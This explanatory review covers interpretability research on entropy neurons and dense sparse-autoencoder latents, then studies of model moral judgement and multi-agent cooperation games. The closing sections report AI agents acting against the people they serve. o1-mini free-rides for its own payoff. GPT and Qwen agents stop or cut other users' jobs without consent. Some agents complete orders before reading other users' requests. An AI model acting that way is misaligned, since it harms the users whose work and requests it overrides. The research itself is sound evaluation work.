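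Their test resembles the one with the frozen divisor. They fixed a neuron at its average activation, then repeated the ablation while holding constant the part of the logits that follows the logarithm of token frequency. If the neuron's effect is smaller the second time, it works largely by raising or lowering the logits of tokens according to how common they are. The team called these token frequency neurons and also found them in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

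Activity in neuron 23.417 of Pythia 410M moves the model's output towards the token frequencies and raises entropy. Its output weights suppress common tokens and promote rare ones, the opposite of what one would expect. The team's explanation is that Pythia on average gives common tokens even more probability than their frequency warrants, so moving closer to the true frequencies means taking probability away from them.

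### Later evidence on entropy neurons

If entropy neurons restrain confidence in repeated text, removing them might make a model copy more from its prompt. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues tested this in *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can copy "Italy", recall "France" or give some other answer.

When the team fixed 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 at their average activation, the model switched to copying in 0.4% of cases where it had recalled the fact and 2.5% of cases where it had given some other answer. Ablating random neurons caused the switch in 0.2% and 0.3% of cases, respectively. For GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3-8B, the figures corresponding to the 2.5% were between 2% and 6.2%. These neurons therefore restrain copying, but only in a small share of cases. In Llama-3-8B, entropy neurons also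 had smaller output weights than other neurons, so large weights are not a reliable way to identify them.

Shrinking all logits equally cannot change which token ranks first. Tighidet and colleagues always took the top token, so the changed answers must come at least partly from some other effect of these neurons. Xu (2026) provides a possible explanation in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*. In ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models, Xu altered the final vector along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least, holding the normalization divisor fixed. Compared with random changes of the same length, these changes moved the logits less but altered the predicted probabilities several times as much on average.

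This can happen because a prediction depends mostly on small differences between a few likely tokens. In Xu's example, both "cup" and "glass" may be likely after "She poured the milk into the". A small change in the gap between their logits can change which one the model predicts, while a large change to the logits of thousands of unlikely tokens has no visible effect. Xu found that the leading candidates tend to differ along these weakly amplified directions.

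The so-called null space may therefore influence predictions directly as well as through normalization. That would fit the weaker normalization effect in Pythia, but Xu did not test individual entropy neurons. Xu's band of directions is also wider than the 1% to 2% that Stolfo and colleagues treated as the null space, and a minority of texts accounted for most of the extra loss.

All of this concerns the probabilities in a model's output. A model that writes "I'm 90% sure" could be reporting those probabilities or drawing on a separate internal signal. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) draws this distinction and groups entropy neurons with output probabilities, so these neurons may not explain the confidence a model states in words.

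### Sparse autoencoders and dense latents

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to break a model's activations into simpler pieces. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers f, called latents, most of which are zero. Its decoder gives each latent a direction, multiplies that direction by the latent's value, and adds up the results to rebuild the original vector:

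f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The W terms are learned weights, the b terms are learned constants, and the function σ keeps latents from being negative. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂ while limiting how many latents can be active. Some SAEs do this with a penalty for active latents, while TopK SAEs keep only the K largest.

Ideally each latent activates rarely and stands for one concept, like the Golden Gate Bridge latent that Anthropic found in a Claude model. But SAEs also learn dense latents, which are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Researchers struggled to say what those tokens had in common, and many suspected that dense latents were artifacts of the training procedure.

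Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many dense latents reflect information the model uses. Stolfo and Xiaoqing Sun of MIT contributed equally to the paper, which they published at NeurIPS with Sachan and others. It followed two workshop papers, including *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* by Stolfo, Wu and Sachan (2025).

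Sun and colleagues began with an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, just before the unembedding. They removed from the model's activations all the directions that the dense latents covered, then trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of latents that activate less often, the new SAE learned dense latents as the original had. The results were the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. This is good evidence that dense latents come from structure in the activations and not just from the training procedure, though it doesn't show that the model uses that structure.

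Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions, because latents cannot be negative. Suppose the model stores a quantity as a position on a line, which can be +3 at one token and −2 at the next. A single latent can represent the +3 but not the −2, which needs a second latent that points the other way and takes the value 2 when the first is zero. If the quantity is present at nearly every token, one of the pair will nearly always be active, which would make both latents dense.

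The other workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that SAEs trained from different random starting points learn different dense latents, but that these latents cover the same set of directions. The latents may therefore be more meaningful as a group than individually.

### What the dense latents track

Sun and colleagues sorted dense latents from SAEs across the layers of Gemma 2 2B into six classes.

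| Class | What the latents track |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which varies from text to text |
| Null-space | Directions that the unembedding nearly ignores |
| Alphabet | The first letter of possible next tokens |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the current token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
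| PCA | The direction in which activations vary most |

Some of these latents would have to be dense to be useful. For example, a model always needs to track how far it is into a sentence to predict when the full stop will come. Latents for sentence position and word type are most common in early layers, those for topics in the middle, and those for next letters and the null space near the end.

Some null-space latents use the same mechanism as entropy neurons. Null-space latents make up 40% of the dense latents at layer 25, and the words on which they are active reveal little about their meaning. When Sun and colleagues removed the direction of latent 14325 from the residual stream, entropy changed far more than it did for random latents, but the change was much smaller when they froze the normalization divisor. The combined activation of 14325 and its opposite, 13748, also correlated strongly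 with output entropy. The SAE recovered this known mechanism without being trained to, although the team knew what to look for. Other null-space latents had almost no effect on entropy, so their role is still unclear.

The same context-binding latent can stand for different things in different texts. In one text, an opposite pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. To test whether such latents affect what the model writes, the team gave Gemma the beginning of a text and boosted one latent of a pair while it wrote the continuation. Another language model then judged whether the continuation was more like the passages that had activated the boosted latent or those that had activated its opposite. For several pairs, boosting a latent reliably moved the continuation towards its topic in that text.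 For one pair at layer 13, 81.5% of the changes in the judge's verdict were in the expected direction.

For the 11 best pairs, the judge answered "unclear" in about 2% to 5% of cases when its example passages came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The team takes this as a sign that the latents' meaning depends on context. But a continuation resembles the text it continues, so some gap would be likely even if the latents had a fixed, abstract meaning. The changed verdicts are better evidence because they show that the latents influence which of a text's topics the model continues with.

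The paper's title overstates its findings. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents and think some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of rarer features. They also found opposite pairs in GPT-2, but nearly all their work on what latents mean comes from one model with 2 billion parameters. The classes also depend on cutoffs the team chose, and some latents fit more than one class.

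### Whether to remove dense latents

Another approach is to train SAEs that don't learn dense latents. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Callum McDougall and Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind tried this in a section of *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a 2025 post they wrote with colleagues. Rajamanoharan later co-wrote the paper with Sun.

The usual penalty depends only on how many latents are active on average. Ten latents that are each active on 5% of tokens get the same penalty as one active on 41% and nine active on 1% each, because the percentages in both sets add up to 50. The DeepMind researchers added a term based on the square of each latent's frequency. The squared percentages add up to 250 for the even set and 1,690 for the uneven one, so the new term discourages dense latents much more than rare ones.

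They tested this on Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with about 131,000 latents. The new penalty removed nearly all the dense latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. Automated interpretability scores tended to improve when the team gave frequent latents more weight. The researchers still weren't sure the SAEs were better, because dense latents might be meaningful, and the penalty might only split each one into several rarer latents that are just as hard to interpret.

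Sun and colleagues' evidence makes both worries more serious. A signal that tracks entropy is relevant to every prediction, so an SAE that can't represent it with a pair of dense latents must either lose it or spread it over many latents. It might be better to penalize only the dense latents that are noise, but nobody can yet reliably tell which those are.

How much this matters depends on how useful SAEs are. In the same post, Smith and colleagues used SAE latents to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). A classifier based on about 20 latents worked on familiar kinds of prompt but did clearly worse on new ones, while a linear probe trained directly on the model's activations was nearly perfect on both. The team made SAE research a lower priority because of this and similar findings. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders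 Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found that simple methods could match SAEs at tasks such as spotting misleading patterns in data.

Sam Marks replied to the DeepMind team that even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly might not produce better classifiers, so classifier tests are weak evidence of whether its latents are accurate. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as a tool for discovery, where the researcher doesn't know in advance what to look for. The null-space latents only partly support this defence, because earlier work on neurons had already found the mechanism.

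Researchers were still finding new uses for SAEs in late 2026. *SAEPO* (2026) uses latents during reinforcement learning to identify which tokens in a response contributed to its success, and *Follow the Features* (2026) uses them to reduce the data needed for instruction tuning. Barez, Wu and colleagues' survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), lists old problems that remain: latents that never activate, duplicate latents, and latents that change with the random starting point of training. Dense latents could also affect the new methods. The SAE in *SAEPO*, for example, limits the average number of active latents but not how often any one of them is active.

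## Moral judgement and cooperation among model agents

Sachan has also co-written studies of how models judge moral cases and how groups of model agents behave when cooperating means giving something up. Zhijing Jin, who led the tests of causal reasoning, worked on all four studies described here.

### Moral judgement

People who think it wrong to cut in line still allow exceptions. In one survey, 88% said a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar could order without waiting, but only 5% would let someone skip a line because their flight leaves in three hours. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) introduced MoralExceptQA, a test built from 148 such cases, in which a model has to predict whether most people would allow the exception. The cases concern three rules: no cutting in line, no interfering with other people's property, and an invented summer-camp ban on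 cannonballing into the pool.

The team's prompt, MoralCoT, works much like CausalCoT. The model answers questions about the rule's purpose, whether the act would defeat that purpose, and who would gain or lose, before giving a verdict. The prompt raised InstructGPT's F1 from 53.9 to 64.5. Delphi++, a model trained on moral judgements, scored 58.3, and guessing scored 49.4. InstructGPT's accuracy rose only from 64% to 66%. Without the prompt, it had judged almost every act impermissible, which is correct in 61% of cases, so the prompt mainly led it to allow some exceptions.

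The people in that study all lived in the United States. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) used about 40 million answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment with participants in more than 200 countries. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two groups, which differ in species, gender, fitness, social status, age or number. The team put 460 of these dilemmas to 19 models in 107 languages. For each of the six attributes, they measured how often a model spared one kind of group over the other, such as the young over the old. They then combined the model's six differences from the human figures into a score from 0 (identical) to 2.45.

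Only three models, all from the Llama 3 family, scored below 0.6. GPT-4o Mini did worst, largely because it made nearly the same choice every time on questions that divide people. It's debatable whether that should count against a model. One that always sided with a 60% majority would get a bad score of about 0.98, although most people would agree with each answer. Scores varied by language, but for most models they had little to do with how many people speak the language. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. Google Translate produced the prompts, so translation errors may explain some of the variation.

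### How GovSim works

A model can predict moral verdicts well and still act badly when restraint costs it something. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) to test what models do in that position, and presented it at NeurIPS. Five agents, each a copy of the same language model with its own memory of events, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. A month has four steps:

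1. Each agent privately decides how much to catch.
2. The program removes all the catches at once. If the agents want more than the lake holds, it hands out the fish at random, one ton at a time.
3. The program publishes every agent's catch, and the agents discuss it in a group chat.
4. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses permanently. Otherwise the run ends after twelve months. Each agent's prompt includes the goal of maximizing its own income over many months, but no instruction to be fair or to protect the lake.

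The sustainability threshold is the most that the group can take without leaving less fish next month. If h is the current stock, it is

f = max{x : 2(h − x) ≥ h}

For a full lake this is 50 tons, or 10 per agent. Suppose each agent takes 12 instead. The group removes 60 tons in the first month, and the remaining 40 double to 80. It removes another 60 in the second month, and the remaining 20 double to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons but find only 40, and catching them all leaves no fish to reproduce. Each agent has caught about 32 tons, compared with 120 from a year of taking 10 a month.

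Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds graze sheep on a common pasture, and in the other, factory owners pollute a shared river. The main measure is the survival rate, the share of runs in which the resource lasts all twelve months. Piatti and colleagues also report how many months it lasted, each agent's total gain, how evenly the agents shared the resource, how much of the possible 600 tons the group took, and how often an agent took more than was sustainable.

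### The 2024 results

Only five models ever kept a resource going for a full year. Each had five runs per scenario.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Survival rate | Average months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 53.3% | 9.3 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 46.7% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40.0% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20.0% | 4.5 |
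| GPT-4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6.7% | 3.9 |

Most of the other models, including Llama-3-70B, used up the resource almost immediately. The ranking of the top models means little, because GPT-4o beat Claude-3 Opus by only one run out of 15 and the order changes with the scenario. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the pasture and river scenarios are harder because the agents must track two linked quantities, such as sheep and grass.

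A group can also survive by catching too little. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo both kept the lake's fish stock from collapsing in every run, but GPT-4o's agents caught an average of 71 tons each, while GPT-4-turbo's caught 109.

To see whether cooperation could withstand a selfish agent, the team let four GPT-4o agents manage the resource for three months, then added a fifth. They prompted it to want only money and not care whether any fish were left. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average gain from 66 to 35 units. The resource survived in five runs, all in the fishery. In one of these, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, and the others persuaded it to catch less.

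Discussion also mattered in the ordinary runs, where overuse rose by 22% when the team removed the discussion step for the four best models. With discussion, the agents usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. The team used GPT-4-turbo to label the messages, and it classed 54% as negotiation, 45% as sharing information, and only 1% as a third group that included excuses and punishment.

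The models' failures seem to come more from poor planning than from greed. When the team asked models to pick a catch on their own, they chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. A model's score on that test accounted for 92% of the variation in how long its groups survived. This is only a correlation, and stronger models tend to be better at everything, but it suggests that many agents didn't foresee how their catch would affect the lake.

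### Universalization and the number in the prompt

Universalization means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. Psychologists have found that people reason this way about shared resources, so Piatti and colleagues tried it with their agents by adding a statement to each agent's memory. In the fishery, the statement was that if everyone caught more than a given number of tons, the fish population would shrink next month. In cases where groups had not already lasted the full year, they survived four months longer on average with this addition, and each agent gained 29 more units. In the fishery, Claude-3 Haiku went from surviving in none of its five runs to surviving in all of them.

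However, the sentence also gives the agents the sustainability threshold, which many of them couldn't work out. The improvement might therefore come from the number and have little to do with moral reasoning. GPT-4o's results in the fishery support this explanation. Its groups already survived every run without the sentence, and with it each agent's catch rose from 71 tons to 117. An appeal to restraint is unlikely to make agents fish more, but knowing the exact limit lets them fish right up to it. The number wasn't always enough, since Llama-3-70B survived every run in the fishery and the river with the added sentence but still ruined the pasture in the first month.

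Three teams have since repeated parts of the study. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, found the same basic pattern in the fishery, with three runs for each set-up. Large models survived with or without the sentence, and smaller ones failed without it. Because the team used the same wording as the original study, its results can't separate the effect of the principle from the effect of the number.

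Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, did try to separate them. They confirmed that the original prompt helps, but concluded that most of the improvement came from the numerical instruction. Prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, compared more and less abstract versions of universalization. Older models benefited little without an explicit limit, while newer ones coped better with an implied one. Universalization in GovSim thus seems to have worked mainly by giving models the result of a calculation they couldn't do themselves.

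The replications also show that the finding that only the largest models can cooperate is out of date. Silverio and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which is small enough to run on one large graphics card, could sustain the resource. Curvo and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 and the weaker GPT-4o-mini in the same group and found that the stronger agents could lead the weaker ones to behave more like them.

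### Reasoning models in a public goods game

Van Erven and colleagues also found that models trained to reason did better in GovSim than general models of similar size. In another game, reasoning models did worse. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, a paper that Sachan co-wrote, had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the N members of the group, so an agent that contributes c tokens earns

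(20 − c) + 1.6 × (total contributions) / N

If all seven agents are in one group and contribute everything, each earns 32 tokens. An agent that contributes nothing while the other six contribute everything earns 20 + 1.6 × 120/7 ≈ 47, and the others get about 27. Each agent therefore earns the most by keeping its tokens, whatever the others do, but if they all keep their tokens, each earns only 20.

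Before contributing, each agent chooses between a group that allows sanctions and one that doesn't. Members of the sanctioning group get 20 extra tokens, which they can keep or spend on one another. Each token spent either adds one token to another member's earnings or takes away three. If six contributors each spent one token to punish a free rider, the free rider would lose 18 tokens, more than the 15 it had gained by not contributing. But a punisher gives up a token it could have kept, so each member earns more if another member does the punishing.

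| Model | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning group | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 (94%) | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 (74%) | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 (72%) | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 (69%) | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 (63%) | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 (55%) | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 (46%) | 42.9% | 7.2% |
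| o1-preview | 9.2 (46%) | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 (27%) | 28.0% | 69.3% |

People who played the original version of the game contributed 18.3 tokens on average, close to Llama's figure. They punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the reverse. Llama's written explanations often mentioned the effect on the group, while o1-mini wrote in one of its explanations that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

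The gap between the two kinds of model is large, but it's not clear that reasoning causes it. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so something else in their training could be responsible. Within o3-mini, more reasoning effort went with higher contributions, the opposite of what one would expect from the paper's title. That trend is also weak evidence, because the high-effort version had only one run. The o1-preview model also had only one run.

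Other research supports the general finding. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared models with and without explicit reasoning in six games of cooperation and punishment, and found that the reasoning models consistently cooperated less.

The payoffs probably explain much of the difference from GovSim. In GovSim, an agent that plans ahead has a selfish reason to prevent collapse, since an equal share of the whole lake gives it 20 tons once, while a sustainable catch gives it 120 tons over the year. In the public goods game, a selfish agent that works out the payoffs correctly will contribute nothing, at least where nobody will punish it.

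A group in GovSim can still survive some cheating. If one agent takes 20 tons while the others take 10, the lake recovers to only 80 tons. The group can restore it by taking 6 tons each the next month. Over the two months, the cheat catches 26 tons and the others catch 16 each, compared with 20 each if everyone had kept to the limit. A high survival rate therefore shows that a group avoided collapse, but not that its members never exploited one another.

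The two studies differ in other ways that could matter. GovSim's agents have names and talk every month, so they can make agreements and confront anyone who breaks them. Agents in the public goods game can't send messages, and their labels change every round. GovSim's agents are also prompted to seek long-run income, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave theirs no goal.

### Newer tests of agent groups

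In both games, the score is a payoff inside the game. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on more practical tasks, such as scheduling patients at a full clinic or placing a group food order. Each agent worked for a different user, and they compared these groups of agents with a single coordinator that served everyone.

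In one task, 4 to 16 agents working for researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Groups of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result when they could exchange messages and 7% when they couldn't, compared with 64% for an Opus 5 coordinator. Inaction and unfinished jobs were bigger problems than greed. As groups of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from 4 to 16, the share that did anything fell from 66% to 10%, and groups also spent much of the budget on jobs they never finished.

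Scores rose when the group had a lead agent, which had no jobs of its own and was instructed to rank everyone's jobs by value. Groups of 4 and 8 scored higher with a lead agent than with the coordinator. As with the stated threshold in GovSim, the agents did better when told what to aim for.

Models also differed in how they treated other users' work. Opus 5 agents never stopped or cut back another agent's job without that agent's consent, while GPT and Qwen agents did so about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a group can score well while its agents do things users would object to. A Claude model judged whether the other agent had consented, and the team didn't check its judgements against people's.

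Communication helped less reliably than in GovSim. For four of the five models, clinic groups that couldn't send messages did at least as well as groups that could. The agents there could still read shared patient notes, which may have made messages less useful. In the group orders, an agent often completed the purchase before reading a message with another user's request. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, the agent honoured the request in 73% of reruns, compared with 46% without the block.

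Groups can also fail because their members are too alike. In one test from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine identical agents each had to send a job to service A, which could complete six, or service B, which could complete two. The agents didn't know these capacities and couldn't see one another's choices. After they learned that a job had succeeded at A, all nine sometimes chose A, so three jobs failed and B went unused. If each agent had instead chosen A with a probability of 81%, the group would have completed 7.3 jobs on average.
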